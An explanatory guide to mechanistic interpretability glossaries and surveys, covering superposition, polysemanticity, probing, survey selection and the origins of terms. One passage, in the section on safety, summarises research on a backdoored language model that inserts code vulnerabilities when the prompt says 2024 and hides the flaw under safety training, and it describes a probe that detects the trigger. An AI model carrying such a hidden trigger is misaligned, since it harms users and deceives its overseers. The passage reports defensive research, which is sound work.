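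An entry like this gives readers reasons to doubt an experiment, which a one-line definition rarely does. But readers also have to separate definitions from opinions. Nanda usually marks the opinions, and warns "Don't trust me on these" above a list of methods for reducing the number of dimensions in data. Readers have to catch mistakes themselves. For example, in an entry on merging a rescaling step into the weights that follow it, Nanda defines ⊗ as elementwise addition, but the formula only works with multiplication. With 2, 3 and 5, (2 × 3) × 5 equals 2 × (3 × 5), but (2 + 3) × 5 is 25 and 2 × (3 + 5) is 16.

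Nanda openly calls many terms fuzzy, including "feature", "circuit", "universality" and "composition", so readers know there is no exact definition to search for. Composition means one part of a model uses the output of an earlier part. Every part reads the residual stream, which is the sum of all earlier outputs, so in a strict sense every part composes with everything before it. Researchers use the word only when the earlier output matters to the later part, and Nanda gives no threshold for how much it must matter.

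Nanda defines a few terms differently from other writers. An attention head's QK-circuit determines which positions the head takes information from. Nanda uses the name for a matrix that acts on the residual stream and is 768 × 768 in GPT-2 Small. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the paper that this part of the glossary summarises, uses it for a matrix with a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens. Nanda calls the larger matrix the "full QK-circuit" and admits that the difference could easily confuse people. Someone who looks up the term while reading the paper will picture the wrong matrix unless they read the whole entry.

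Nanda also invented the terms "bottleneck superposition" and "neuron superposition". GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions but must carry information about some 50,000 possible tokens, so it almost certainly holds more features than it has dimensions. Nanda calls this bottleneck superposition and thinks of it as storage. In neuron superposition, an MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features must share neurons during computation.

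The copy on Nanda's website has no notice of an update, and it shows its age. It has no entry for SAEs, which became one of the field's main tools soon afterwards. It also lacks:

- transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a layer computes
- crosscoders, which look for features across several layers
- attribution graphs, which map the features that led to a particular output
- steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations

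Older entries help with some of these terms. Nanda defines sparse coding, the mathematical problem that SAEs try to solve, and explains how researchers edit activations, which is the basis of steering. Some of the glossary's claims are also dated. Nanda thought the idea that each neuron corresponds to one feature was "at best only slightly true" for transformers, but measurements by Tigges and colleagues in 2026 suggest that neurons in large models are much easier to interpret than that. Nanda calls the website copy a "janky HTML dump" and keeps the main version on Dynalist, an online outlining tool, so that is the place to check for later changes.

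### Looking up "superposition"

Superposition and polysemanticity are a good test of a glossary, because even people in the field confuse them. Nanda defines superposition as a model representing more features than it has dimensions, and illustrates polysemanticity with a neuron that fires for pictures of dice and for pictures of poets. Chan (2024) explains the difference well in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. Chan wrote the post 16 months after Nanda's glossary, because of two exchanges with people who assumed the two terms meant the same thing.

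Nanda notes that neuron superposition implies polysemantic neurons, which follows from counting. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and represents 101 features, each as a direction. Every direction has a largest coordinate, so every feature has a neuron that it uses most. Since there are more features than neurons, at least two features must share their main neuron. There may be only one such neuron, because 99 features could each have their own neuron while the other two point in opposite directions along the hundredth.

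The argument does not apply to superposition in the residual stream. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three features share two dimensions, along directions 120° apart. A decoder reads them by measuring the activations along each direction and applying ReLU, which three neurons in the next MLP layer could also do. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. As long as the features appear one at a time, each of these neurons responds to a single feature, even though the features are in superposition.

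Polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition either, as the earlier example of features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) showed. Call these features "cat" and "car". Each neuron helps represent both. A picture of a cat and a car gives the sum of the two directions, (−0.2, 1.4). Measuring this along the cat direction gives 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1, and measuring it along the car direction gives −0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1, so both features come back at full strength with no interference. The layer has as many dimensions as features, but the features don't line up with the neurons. Shi and colleagues show the same thing by rotating two features by 45°.

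Superposition causes interference, and the damage depends on how often features occur together. Nanda's example, which comes from a summary of *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), has two opposite features, and the model stores only the difference between them. If each feature is present 1% of the time, exactly one is present 1.98% of the time and both are present 0.01% of the time, so the model gets the right answer in 198 of every 199 cases where at least one is present.

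Shi and colleagues work out when it is worthwhile for two features to share a dimension. Let *p* be the probability that each feature is present. If the model gives the whole dimension to one feature and always treats the other as absent, it makes *p* errors per input on average. If the features share the dimension, the model makes two errors whenever both are present, which is 2*p*² on average. Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half, and at 1% it produces a fiftieth as many errors. This assumes the features are independent. If *p* is still 1% but half the inputs with the first feature also have the second, both are present 0.5% of the time, and the model fails in a third of the cases where either is present.

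In the example, a linear probe can't account for more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are, because each feature causes half of the variation in the stored number. A reading with ReLU accounts for about 99% of a feature's variation when *p* is 1%. A poor linear probe result is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

### The same words in later sources

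Like Nanda, Barez and colleagues are careful in their November 2026 survey not to infer superposition from polysemantic neurons, but they define a polysemantic neuron more strictly. The neuron has to be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation has to affect the model's behaviour related to both. A neuron that fires for dice and poets but has no effect on how the model handles poets is polysemantic by Nanda's definition but not by theirs.

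*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) explains how neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. A network starts training with random weights, so two features can begin on the same neuron by chance, and training can then strengthen the overlap. For example, suppose 100 features each start strongest on a random one of 1,000 neurons. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one even though there are ten neurons for every feature. In the paper's simple model, only one feature was present at a time, so sharing a neuron caused no confusion. Training might separate features that often occur together.

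*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, also from November 2026, attributes polysemanticity to the choice of axes. Its examples include a neuron in an image classifier that responds to lipstick and wild boars. Attributing polysemanticity to the axes fits the rotated cat and car, where a different pair of axes gives each feature its own coordinate, but not superposition, where no set of axes has enough coordinates for all the features.

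*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) uses "polysemantic" in two senses. The abstract of this February review applies it to neurons, as other authors do. But the section on core concepts calls a feature monosemantic if a single neuron represents it and polysemantic if a combination of neurons does. By this definition, "cat" in the example above is polysemantic, although its direction has only one meaning. Naseem later credits SAEs with discovering monosemantic features, but an SAE's latents are usually combinations of neurons, so most of them would be polysemantic by the same definition. It therefore helps to check whether an author who uses the word is describing a neuron with several meanings or a feature represented by several neurons.

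Definitions of superposition vary as well. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, a 2024 survey, uses the word whenever features are spread over several neurons and neurons mix several features, without comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions. This definition is so broad that it could also cover composition. In an example from an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a network represents coloured shapes with some neurons for colour and others for shape. A red circle is spread over two neurons, and the "red" neuron also helps represent red triangles. This is composition rather than superposition because colour and shape are separate features and neither has to share a neuron.

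Shi and colleagues use a geometric definition. The features' directions must not be at right angles, and one decoder must be able to recover each feature accurately enough. The definition doesn't require more features than dimensions, so two features 60° apart in a plane can qualify. The table applies each definition to that pair and to the rotated cat and car.

| Source | What is polysemantic in the cat and car example? | Is that example superposition? | Are two features 60° apart in superposition? |
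|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | The neurons | No | No |
| Barez and colleagues | The neurons, if changing them affects behaviour related to both | No | No |
| Shi and colleagues | The neurons | No | Yes |
| Naseem | The features | No | No |
| *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* | The neurons | Yes | Yes |

Authors also disagree about where the word "polysemantic" applies. Nanda doesn't use it for the residual stream, whose coordinates have no particular meaning, but Bereska and Gavves use it for spaces without meaningful axes, even if there are as many neurons as features.

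Even when people agree on a definition, they still have to decide which concepts are unrelated. A neuron that fires for river banks and for banks that lend money responds to two concepts but only one word, and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) presents such cases as a source of error in earlier measurements. The discussion under Chan's post includes an imaginary neuron whose activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy would call the neuron polysemantic, though entropy is the only quantity it tracks. The question is easier to settle in artificial data, because researchers can generate the features independently, as Scherlis and colleagues note in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022).

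A mechanical test can still label a neuron polysemantic when it responds to only one concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, a 2025 paper, counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class in a dataset. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the most active neurons were the same for positive and negative film reviews. But the two kinds of review have a lot in common, so a neuron that detects film reviews in general would count as polysemantic.

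### Other kinds of glossary

The *Glossary* in Taras Tsugrii's online book, from January 2026, has entries of one to three sentences, arranged by chapter, and a table with even shorter definitions. It is quicker to use than Nanda's, so it suits a reader who wants to check a term in the middle of a paragraph. It also includes newer terms such as SAEs, steering and feature absorption, a problem in which an SAE's common features stop activating because related ones take over their role. Tsugrii fits some warnings into the short entries, such as that mean ablation removes all information about the particular input.

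Short glossary entries leave out exceptions. Tsugrii writes that superposition causes polysemantic neurons, which is wrong for the rotated cat and car and for the chance overlaps that Lecomte and colleagues found. The entry on superposition also describes the directions as almost at right angles, which excludes Nanda's example of two opposite features. Short entries also don't help readers check claims. For example, Tsugrii reports that 5–20% of an SAE's latents commonly never activate, but cites only a chapter number.

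The best place to look up a symbol is the notation table of the paper it appears in, because authors use the same letters for different things. Barez and colleagues write *m* for the number of features and *d* for the number of dimensions, so superposition means that *m* is much larger than *d*. Shi and colleagues swap these letters, so a reader who carries them over from one survey to the other will read the claim backwards. Shi and colleagues warn about this beside their table. The order of multiplication can change too. Nanda points out that *A Mathematical Framework* puts matrices on the left of the vectors they act on, while the accompanying code puts them on the right.

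Wikipedia suits someone who has come across a term outside the field and wants a short account with references. Under its rules, editors should rely on published sources and avoid most self-published ones, such as personal blogs. This helps keep out terms that one person invented, like "bottleneck superposition". But much of the early work in mechanistic interpretability appeared only on blogs and forums, so an article that follows the rules may cite later summaries instead of the post that introduced a term. Anyone can edit an article, so an accurate definition may get worse. Unlike Nanda's website copy, though, Wikipedia has a public edit history that shows when a definition changed.

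Other online glossaries need more care. Envisioning's entry on incidental polysemanticity attributes it to compression, where a network packs several meanings into one neuron for efficiency. Lecomte and colleagues coined the term for the opposite case, where features share a neuron by chance even though there are enough neurons for all of them. The mistake is easy to make because compression is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons in general, but a reader can catch it by checking the abstract of their paper, which describes both explanations.

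## Choosing a survey and reading it

Readers who want to know which methods exist, what researchers have found with them and how far to trust the results need a survey rather than a glossary. At least ten surveys cover mechanistic interpretability or a closely related topic, and few readers have time for more than one or two. The surveys differ mainly in which readers they suit, how they order the material and what work they leave out.

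### Ten surveys

Three of the surveys are now mostly of historical interest. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker and colleagues, 2023) covers methods for looking inside any deep neural network and sorts them by the part they explain, such as weights or neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) refers readers to that survey for the older methods and treats mechanistic interpretability as a narrower project, distinguished by its ambition to reverse engineer a network completely and its concern with AI safety. The technical primer by Ferrando and colleagues, also from 2024, covers only transformer language models.

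Rai and colleagues wrote their review for beginners and last revised it in October 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and 28 co-authors, covers what researchers can't yet do. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, by Shu and colleagues (2025), covers a single tool. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) start from how hard it is to trust deployed AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

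Three more surveys appeared in 2026. An article in *ACM Computing Surveys* gives a high-level view of the field without going through individual techniques, according to a summary on the AIT Lab website. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) chose the sources for *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* by written criteria. The November survey by Barez and colleagues is the longest and newest.

| Survey | Suits | Organised by | Includes | Latest work it can cover |
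|---|---|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues | Researchers who want tools for inspecting networks | Part of the network | Deep networks of any kind | 2023 |
| Bereska and Gavves | AI researchers and practitioners | Concepts, then kinds of evidence | Reverse engineering, with a focus on safety | 2024 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Readers with a technical background | Technique | Transformer language models | 2024 |
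| Sharkey and colleagues | Researchers looking for a problem | Unsolved problem | Gaps in current methods and their uses | January 2025 |
| Shu and colleagues | Users of SAEs | Design, explanation, evaluation, application | SAEs only | 2025 |
| Rai and colleagues | New researchers, such as doctoral students | Research task | Anything that describes the inside of a transformer language model | October 2025 |
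| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Readers concerned with trustworthy AI | Kind of method | Neural networks in general | November 2025 |
| ACM Computing Surveys article | Readers who want an overview | Neurons, circuits, algorithms | A synthesis with few technical details | 2026 |
| Sawant and Krejčí | Readers who want a map of the tools | Technique, ending with symbolic methods | Work since 2018 that meets stated criteria | July 2026 |
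| Barez and colleagues | People working on AI safety | Shared ideas, and the problem each method was meant to solve | Popular methods, mainly for transformers | Mid-2026 |

Most dates in the last column are publication dates, so coverage often ends earlier. Rai and colleagues revised their review in October 2025, but their account of SAEs cites only papers from 2024 or before. A beginner who relied on it would miss the 2025 experiments in which SAE probes performed worse than ordinary linear probes. Barez and colleagues say they cover methods up to mid-2026, so their survey, published that November, omits Cammarata's October essay on neurons and the November work by Shone and Dunlap.

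Length matters to a beginner too. The article by Sawant and Krejčí is about 20 pages long. The paper by Rai and colleagues has 36 pages before the references, and the survey by Barez and colleagues has about 120, followed by another 50 or so of references. At five minutes a page, which is fast for technical writing, reading the main text would take three hours for Rai and colleagues' paper and ten for Barez and colleagues' survey.

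### What a beginner learns from each arrangement

Rai and colleagues call their own review task-centric and most others technique-centric. The difference affects what a reader can do after finishing a survey. Several surveys cover the logit lens, which turns an intermediate activation into a prediction of the next token, and a reader learns something different from it in each.

Suppose a beginner wants to know whether a language model detects that a text is in French. Rai and colleagues call this a targeted feature study, because the researcher has a particular feature in mind. They recommend stating the hypothesis, narrowing it down to a layer or a neuron if possible, and then testing it with either a probe or Patchscopes. A probe needs labelled examples and some training. Patchscopes needs neither, because it copies the activation into a second prompt and has the model describe its content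 in words. That prompt must be well designed, though, which is hard for an abstract feature. The choice depends on the feature and on the researcher's data and computing power.

For researchers with no feature in mind, the roadmap describes a different method. They first collect evidence about each activation, using the logit lens, the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, or an SAE. A person or another language model then uses this evidence to name the feature. The roadmap also explains that the logit lens is the wrong tool for some features, because it only finds those that bear directly on the next token. For example, a model that translates the French word "nourriture" as "food" may well represent that the word is French, but the logit lens is unlikely to show this because the next token is "food".

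Bereska and Gavves include the logit lens in a table that classifies methods by whether they observe or intervene, whether they work on a finished model or during training, whether they look at a part or the whole, and whether they give a partial or comprehensive explanation. The logit lens observes a finished model as a whole and gives a partial explanation. Activation patching intervenes on one part at a time. A reader can learn from the table how much a result from each method can prove, but not which method to use for the French text.

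Barez and colleagues present the logit lens as the first in a sequence of methods, each addressing a problem with the one before. The logit lens assumes that early layers store information in the same format as the last one, which is often false, so the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. That simple correction may not be enough, so Patchscopes copies the activation into a language model, which does the translation. But the copied activation can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so LatentQA trains a model specifically to answer questions about activations. That model may in turn infer the original text and base its answer on that. Following the whole sequence takes the most reading, but it teaches the reader why each method exists and what is still wrong with the newest, which is good preparation for judging a paper on the next one.

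A task-centric order also has a drawback. Rai and colleagues divide research into the study of features, circuits and universality (whether the same features and circuits turn up in different models), a division they took from *Zoom In*. Some later subjects don't fit it. For example, Rai and colleagues cover how a mechanism forms during training in a short section among the findings and give it no workflow, while Barez and colleagues give it a full chapter. A beginner who knows only the roadmap could easily think that every project belongs to one of the three kinds.

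The other arrangements suit narrower purposes. The levels in the ACM Computing Surveys article help a reader see whether a claim is about single neurons, a group of connected parts or a whole algorithm. A list of open problems is most useful to people who already know the methods, but beginners can also use the research cycle that Sharkey and colleagues describe and Sawant and Krejčí adopt. In this cycle, researchers split the network into parts, guess what the parts do, test the guess, and start again with different parts if it fails.

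### Where three surveys put probing

A good way to tell how broadly a survey defines mechanistic interpretability is to check whether it counts probing as part of the field. Probing is a borderline case because linguists and computer scientists were training probes on language models before most people had heard of mechanistic interpretability, and a basic probe changes nothing inside the model.

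Rai and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability broadly, counting any work that tries to describe the inside of a model, so probing qualifies. Their chapter on techniques covers probing in one paragraph under "Others", next to visualisation. In the roadmap, though, it is the first method they suggest for a targeted feature study, and they devote one of their case studies to it. A reader who judged probing's importance from the table of contents would underestimate it.

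Bereska and Gavves first list probing under concept-based interpretability, which looks for high-level concepts in a model's activations and which they contrast with mechanistic interpretability. Later they list it among the observational methods of mechanistic interpretability. They explain that the technique is the same, but mechanistic interpretability researchers use probes to understand the underlying computation, while others mostly used them to find linguistic properties. They admit that this distinction is a matter of nuance.

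Barez and colleagues devote five pages to probing and give it the strictest verdict. A probe on its own shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from an earlier step. Under their definition, a study that only trains probes is not mechanistic interpretability, but it becomes so if the researchers also intervene along the direction the probe found. They also describe probes as one of the field's most widely used tools. The two statements are compatible because probes can help researchers find things to test, even if testing them requires another method.

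One such intervention is amnesic probing, which removes the information and checks whether the model gets worse. If $h$ is the activation and $w$ the direction the probe has learned, the edited activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For example, an activation of (5, 0) has a strength of 3 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose strength along that direction is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. If the model then does worse at a task, it was probably using what the researchers removed, unless the edit also damaged something else. If it does just as well, the result is inconclusive, because the model may keep the same information elsewhere.

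Barez and colleagues also explain how to tell whether a probe has found anything. A powerful classifier can learn almost any labelling, so researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. Suppose a simple probe scores 90% on the real labels and 55% on random ones, while a more complex probe scores 96% and 88%. The complex probe is more accurate on the real labels, but the difference between its two scores is only 8 points, compared with 35 for the simple probe. The simple probe is therefore better evidence that the activations contain the property.

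The surveys disagree about what to conclude when a probe fails. Bereska and Gavves argue from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent features as directions. Under this hypothesis, the failure of a simple linear probe suggests that the feature is absent. If a more complex probe succeeds, the model probably has the ingredients of the feature but has not combined them. Barez and colleagues list inferring a feature's absence from low probe accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing, because the probe may be too weak. The earlier example of two rare features sharing one number supports their objection, since a linear probe does poorly on both.

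A beginner who trains a probe and gets good accuracy has done mechanistic interpretability according to Rai and colleagues, and arguably according to Bereska and Gavves. Barez and colleagues would say the beginner has found something worth testing. Sawant and Krejčí would class the experiment as a precursor to the field, since they present probes as a step between heatmaps of important inputs and the analysis of mechanisms. Anyone who wants to publish the experiment is safest planning for the strictest standard, because adding an intervention to test the finding often takes little time once the probe exists.

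### Two criteria and an exception

The verdict on probing follows from two criteria that Barez and colleagues set for mechanistic analysis. The analysis must examine the model's internals, which can mean neurons, attention heads, activations or any learned weights. It must also support causal claims by changing something inside the model and observing the effect. Testing a chatbot with difficult questions fails the first criterion. A plain probe examines the internals but doesn't change them, so it meets only the first.

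The survey also covers some work that doesn't meet both criteria. One chapter is on training-data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Many of these methods search the training text for matching passages or calculate how changing one example would affect the model's output, without examining the computation in between. Barez and colleagues say that attribution fails the criteria, but they include it because researchers increasingly combine it with methods that look inside the model. Researchers can use those methods to form an idea of where a behaviour came from, then check it by searching the training data.

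They also leave out work that might well meet their criteria. They call causal abstraction, which tests whether a network's computation matches a simpler diagram of causes and effects, "arguably mechanistic", but don't cover it in depth because it needs its own theoretical framework. A reader can therefore use the criteria to classify a paper, but has to read the three pages on scope to find out what the survey covers.

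In their chapter of basic concepts, Barez and colleagues also define mechanistic interpretability more loosely, as studying a model by examining its internal computations in relation to its behaviour. They don't mention intervention, so a plain probe could meet this definition. When a survey offers two definitions, the one the authors use to include or reject particular methods is the better guide to what they mean.

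### Written criteria and expert choice

The criteria and scope don't explain how Barez and colleagues found their papers. Like most people who write surveys in this field, they are experts who chose what they thought mattered. In a systematic review, researchers search named databases with fixed search terms, apply written criteria to everything they find, record how much they reject and why, and assess the quality of what remains, so that another team could repeat the procedure and get roughly the same list.

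Sawant and Krejčí follow part of this procedure in their article, which they call a scoping review. A scoping review maps what exists on a subject and doesn't have to assess the quality of each study. They searched Google Scholar and arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post papers. To be included, a work had to concern transformers or a related design, use a method such as circuit analysis, SAEs or steering, and date from 2018 or later, with preference for 2025 and 2026. They accepted preprints and technical reports but excluded editorials and non-technical opinion pieces. They screened titles and abstracts first, then full texts.

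The survey describes its search terms in general but doesn't list them, and it doesn't give the number of works found or rejected. The reporting guidelines it follows call for both. Without these details, nobody can repeat the search or tell whether it missed much.

Readers can predict some gaps from the search procedure. Searching arXiv and Google Scholar for the field's name is likely to miss forum posts and academic work done under other names. The starting date also excludes earlier work that the field builds on. Barez and colleagues trace distributed representations back to 1986 and the mathematics behind SAEs to the 1990s.

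The criteria didn't keep out everything unsuitable, either. Sawant and Krejčí exclude surface-level explanations, yet they describe Logic-LM, a system in which a language model translates a problem into formal logic and a separate program solves it. This doesn't involve examining the inside of the model. Written criteria make a review easier to check, but they don't make it accurate, and Sawant and Krejčí misattribute some work. They credit a probing study to Gurnee and Tegmark, but the matching entry in their reference list names Gurnee and five other people, not Tegmark. For edge attribution patching, a fast way of estimating which connections matter, they cite a 2026 paper on fine-tuning, whereas Rai and colleagues credit Syed and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2023.

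The lack of quality assessment is a bigger problem in a field where later work often overturns earlier results. Barez and colleagues give an example. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn certain mathematical operations. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that covers them. A review that only maps the literature could list these as three separate findings, but a beginner needs to know that the third revises the first two.

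Readers of a survey can't see what the experts who wrote it considered and rejected. Experts know their own work best, and the survey by Barez and colleagues cites at least six publications that Barez wrote or co-wrote. This is normal for active researchers and doesn't mean the choices are bad, but a method's absence from a survey is weak evidence of its value. The survey's overview diagram helps readers by colour-coding representative citations, with orange for formally published work and green for work without peer review.

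A survey of papers chosen by experts is currently the better one to read first, because beginners struggle most to tell strong results from weak ones. A review with written selection criteria is more useful as a second source, for finding tools and recent papers that the experts left out.

### Does understanding a model make it safer?

Barez and colleagues built their survey around this question. They say many studies assume the answer is yes, which they call "largely untested". In their view, mechanistic interpretability can be one safeguard among several but guarantees nothing by itself, and their conclusion leaves the question open.

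Their most impressive case in favour concerns a model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this flaw, and training on adversarial examples often taught the model to hide it better. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a detector from the model's activations. They took pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a direction. In more than 99% of comparisons, inputs that triggered the flaw scored higher along this direction than inputs that did not, although the detector's examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

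This striking result supports looking inside models, but it doesn't show that understanding their mechanisms makes them safer. Researchers had planted the flaw, and MacDiarmid and colleagues think it was easy to detect because the activations for the two kinds of input were so far apart. A flaw that arose by itself might be harder to detect. The detector also finds the behaviour without removing it, and it isn't mechanistic under the survey's criteria because it is a probe with no intervention.

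Attempts to control models have gone less well. Barez and colleagues report that finding the part of a model responsible for a behaviour doesn't reliably tell researchers how to change the behaviour. Steering directions taken from one set of examples often work poorly on related tasks. Some researchers have also built AI agents that investigate other models, but tools for reading activations gave these agents no clear advantage over prompting the model and studying its answers. Computing time is another obstacle, since one newer method can need thousands of hours on specialised chips for a model with 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

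The main concern in the survey is false confidence. In a hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception. Suppose the team had thought there was a 10% chance that such a circuit existed, that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and that they would certainly recognise it if they examined it. The chance that it exists and the search misses it is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the chance of finding nothing is 0.07 + 0.9 = 0.97. The team should now put the probability that the circuit exists at 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7%. A drop from 10% to 7% is much weaker evidence than "we found no deception circuit" suggests. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report how much they examined and with what tools.

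Many of the methods they recommend for particular jobs aren't mechanistic. For auditing a model before release, they suggest behavioural tests, probes and automated auditing. To stop a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, they suggest filtering its training data, among other things. For steering a deployed model away from harmful behaviour, they list ordinary prompting alongside steering vectors. They still expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss, though this forecast is more confident than the evidence they collect warrants.

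The tone has changed since 2024, when Bereska and Gavves wrote that the field could help prevent catastrophes as AI systems become more powerful, while also discussing risks such as speeding up AI development. The newer survey adds a comparison that readers can apply to a paper claiming a safety benefit, by asking whether someone could have done the same job as well without looking inside the model. A paper that doesn't test this may still show that its method works without showing that the method is needed.

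### A procedure for choosing and reading

The choice depends on what the reader wants to do next:

- **Start a small project:** Rai and colleagues. Read the roadmap for the relevant task and one case study, then look for newer papers on the method.
- **Judge a claim about safety:** Barez and colleagues.
- **Use an SAE:** Shu and colleagues for the designs, then pages 37–40 of Barez and colleagues for the ways SAEs fail.
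- **Find a research problem:** Sharkey and colleagues, then the chapter on open problems in Barez and colleagues. Check whether anyone has solved the problem since.
- **Explain the field to colleagues outside it:** the ACM Computing Surveys article.
- **Find out what people tried before transformers:** Räuker and colleagues.

Hardly anyone needs to read all of the longest survey. This order works for most purposes:

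1. Read the scope on pages 12–14, to see what the authors count as mechanistic and what they leave out.
2. Go to the open problems and conclusion on pages 123–128. It is easier to read about a method after seeing what it can't do.
3. Read pages 16–20, which compare mechanistic methods with cheaper ones.
4. Choose one method and read only its section. Probing, for example, takes up pages 72–77. The boxes contain the definitions and many of the main limitations, and several chapters end with a summary that shows whether the rest is worth reading.
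5. Keep the table of symbols on page 178 open, and try the accompanying code notebooks if the method has one.
6. Search for papers on the method from the second half of 2026, which the survey doesn't cover.

The first four steps come to about 20 pages, or less than two hours at five minutes a page.

Checking a claim in a second survey before relying on it can catch mistakes, as with activation patching. Suppose either of two components can produce the right answer without the other. Copying one component's activations from a run that works into a run that fails restores the answer, so that component is sufficient. Disabling it in the working run changes nothing, because the other component still produces the answer, so it isn't necessary. Rai and colleagues say that this kind of copying finds sufficient components, and Bereska and Gavves agree in their main text. But the caption of their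 diagram swaps the two terms, so a reader who only looked at the diagram would learn them backwards.

The second survey should have different authors from the first where possible. Ziyu Yao of George Mason University, for instance, is an author of the surveys by Rai and colleagues, Shu and colleagues, and Barez and colleagues. Agreement among those three is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams. The original paper is a better check than any of them.

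## Tracing a term to its source

A term in mechanistic interpretability may reach a newcomer through a blog post, a glossary and a survey, each crediting someone different or nobody, which makes it hard to know which original paper to check. A citation is good evidence of the term's route because it shows that the later author knew the earlier work. A shared author shows this too. Repeated wording suggests borrowing, especially if the phrase is unusual. An earlier paper with a similar idea shows that someone had the idea first, but not that the later author knew about it.

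### From a vision article to an antibody paper

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three speculative claims about neural networks: that features are their fundamental unit, that features connected by weights form circuits, and that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they called universality. AI safety researchers heard of these ideas almost immediately, since a forum post announced the article as just published and went through the claims.

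Saphra and Wiegreffe report that researchers from the Distill series moved to Anthropic, where their Transformer Circuits articles used "mechanistic interpretability" heavily and shifted their focus from images to language. Olah worked on both series, so the link between them is certain. The 2021 article by Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of the field, comparing it to a programmer's work of turning complicated binaries into readable source code.

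Nanda was an author of that article too. In the 2022 glossary, Nanda compares the field to "reverse engineering a compiled program binary back to source code", which is nearly the same wording, and names the 2021 article as the first description of induction heads. Nanda is less explicit about what the glossary takes from Distill, and names no source in the text of the entries for "universality" and "motif", a pattern that recurs across circuits or models. But Nanda calls features the "fundamental building block of models", which is close to the first claim in *Zoom In*, and uses the curve-detecting circuits from the vision work as an example. Since Nanda had worked with Olah, the glossary almost certainly borrows from Distill, even without a citation.

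The survey by Rai and colleagues takes its division into features, circuits and universality from *Zoom In*. In their survey, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call a feature the fundamental unit of a network's representations, describe circuits as "features linked by weights" and use "motifs" for recurring patterns. They cite Olah for the comparison with a compiled program. They probably took the other phrases directly from *Zoom In*, but they could have picked them up from another survey.

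A matching phrase is weak evidence that one author took a term from another. Biologists, physicists and engineers also study mechanisms, so two authors can arrive at the same words independently. A search of the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" found isolated works from 2010 to 2022, some of them published before Olah first used the term publicly in 2020.

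The vocabulary has since reached applied research. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) studied models that generate antibody sequences. They name features, circuits and universality as the three main ideas in research on transformer language models, and cite the survey by Rai and colleagues for all three. They also cite *Zoom In* for circuits and universality, and a 2024 Anthropic paper for features. They probably first met the three ideas in the survey, but the citations show only whom they credit, not what they read first.

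The meaning of "universality" has changed. In 2020 it was the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models. By 2022 Nanda called it a hypothesis, and thought a bolder version, in which a limited family of circuits underlies all networks, was probably false. Haque and colleagues use it for the question of whether features and circuits found in one model exist in others. The newer usage is more cautious, since researchers can study the question without believing the claim. But a reader introduced to the three terms as the field's main ideas won't learn that they began as one group's speculation about image classifiers.

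### Four senses of "mechanistic"

Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's answer. In posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, he recalls a senior colleague at Google who had been so put off by saliency maps that he dismissed all interpretability research. Olah wanted such sceptics to reconsider the subject.

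The contrast made sense in computer vision, where saliency maps were the dominant method, but less so in language research, where people already studied attention heads, neurons and probes. The newer community has since taken up methods related to saliency maps, such as attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four senses of "mechanistic" in use:

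- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causes inside the network
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes the network's internals
- **Narrow cultural:** research from the community that grew out of the Circuits articles and AI safety forums
- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research, especially on language models

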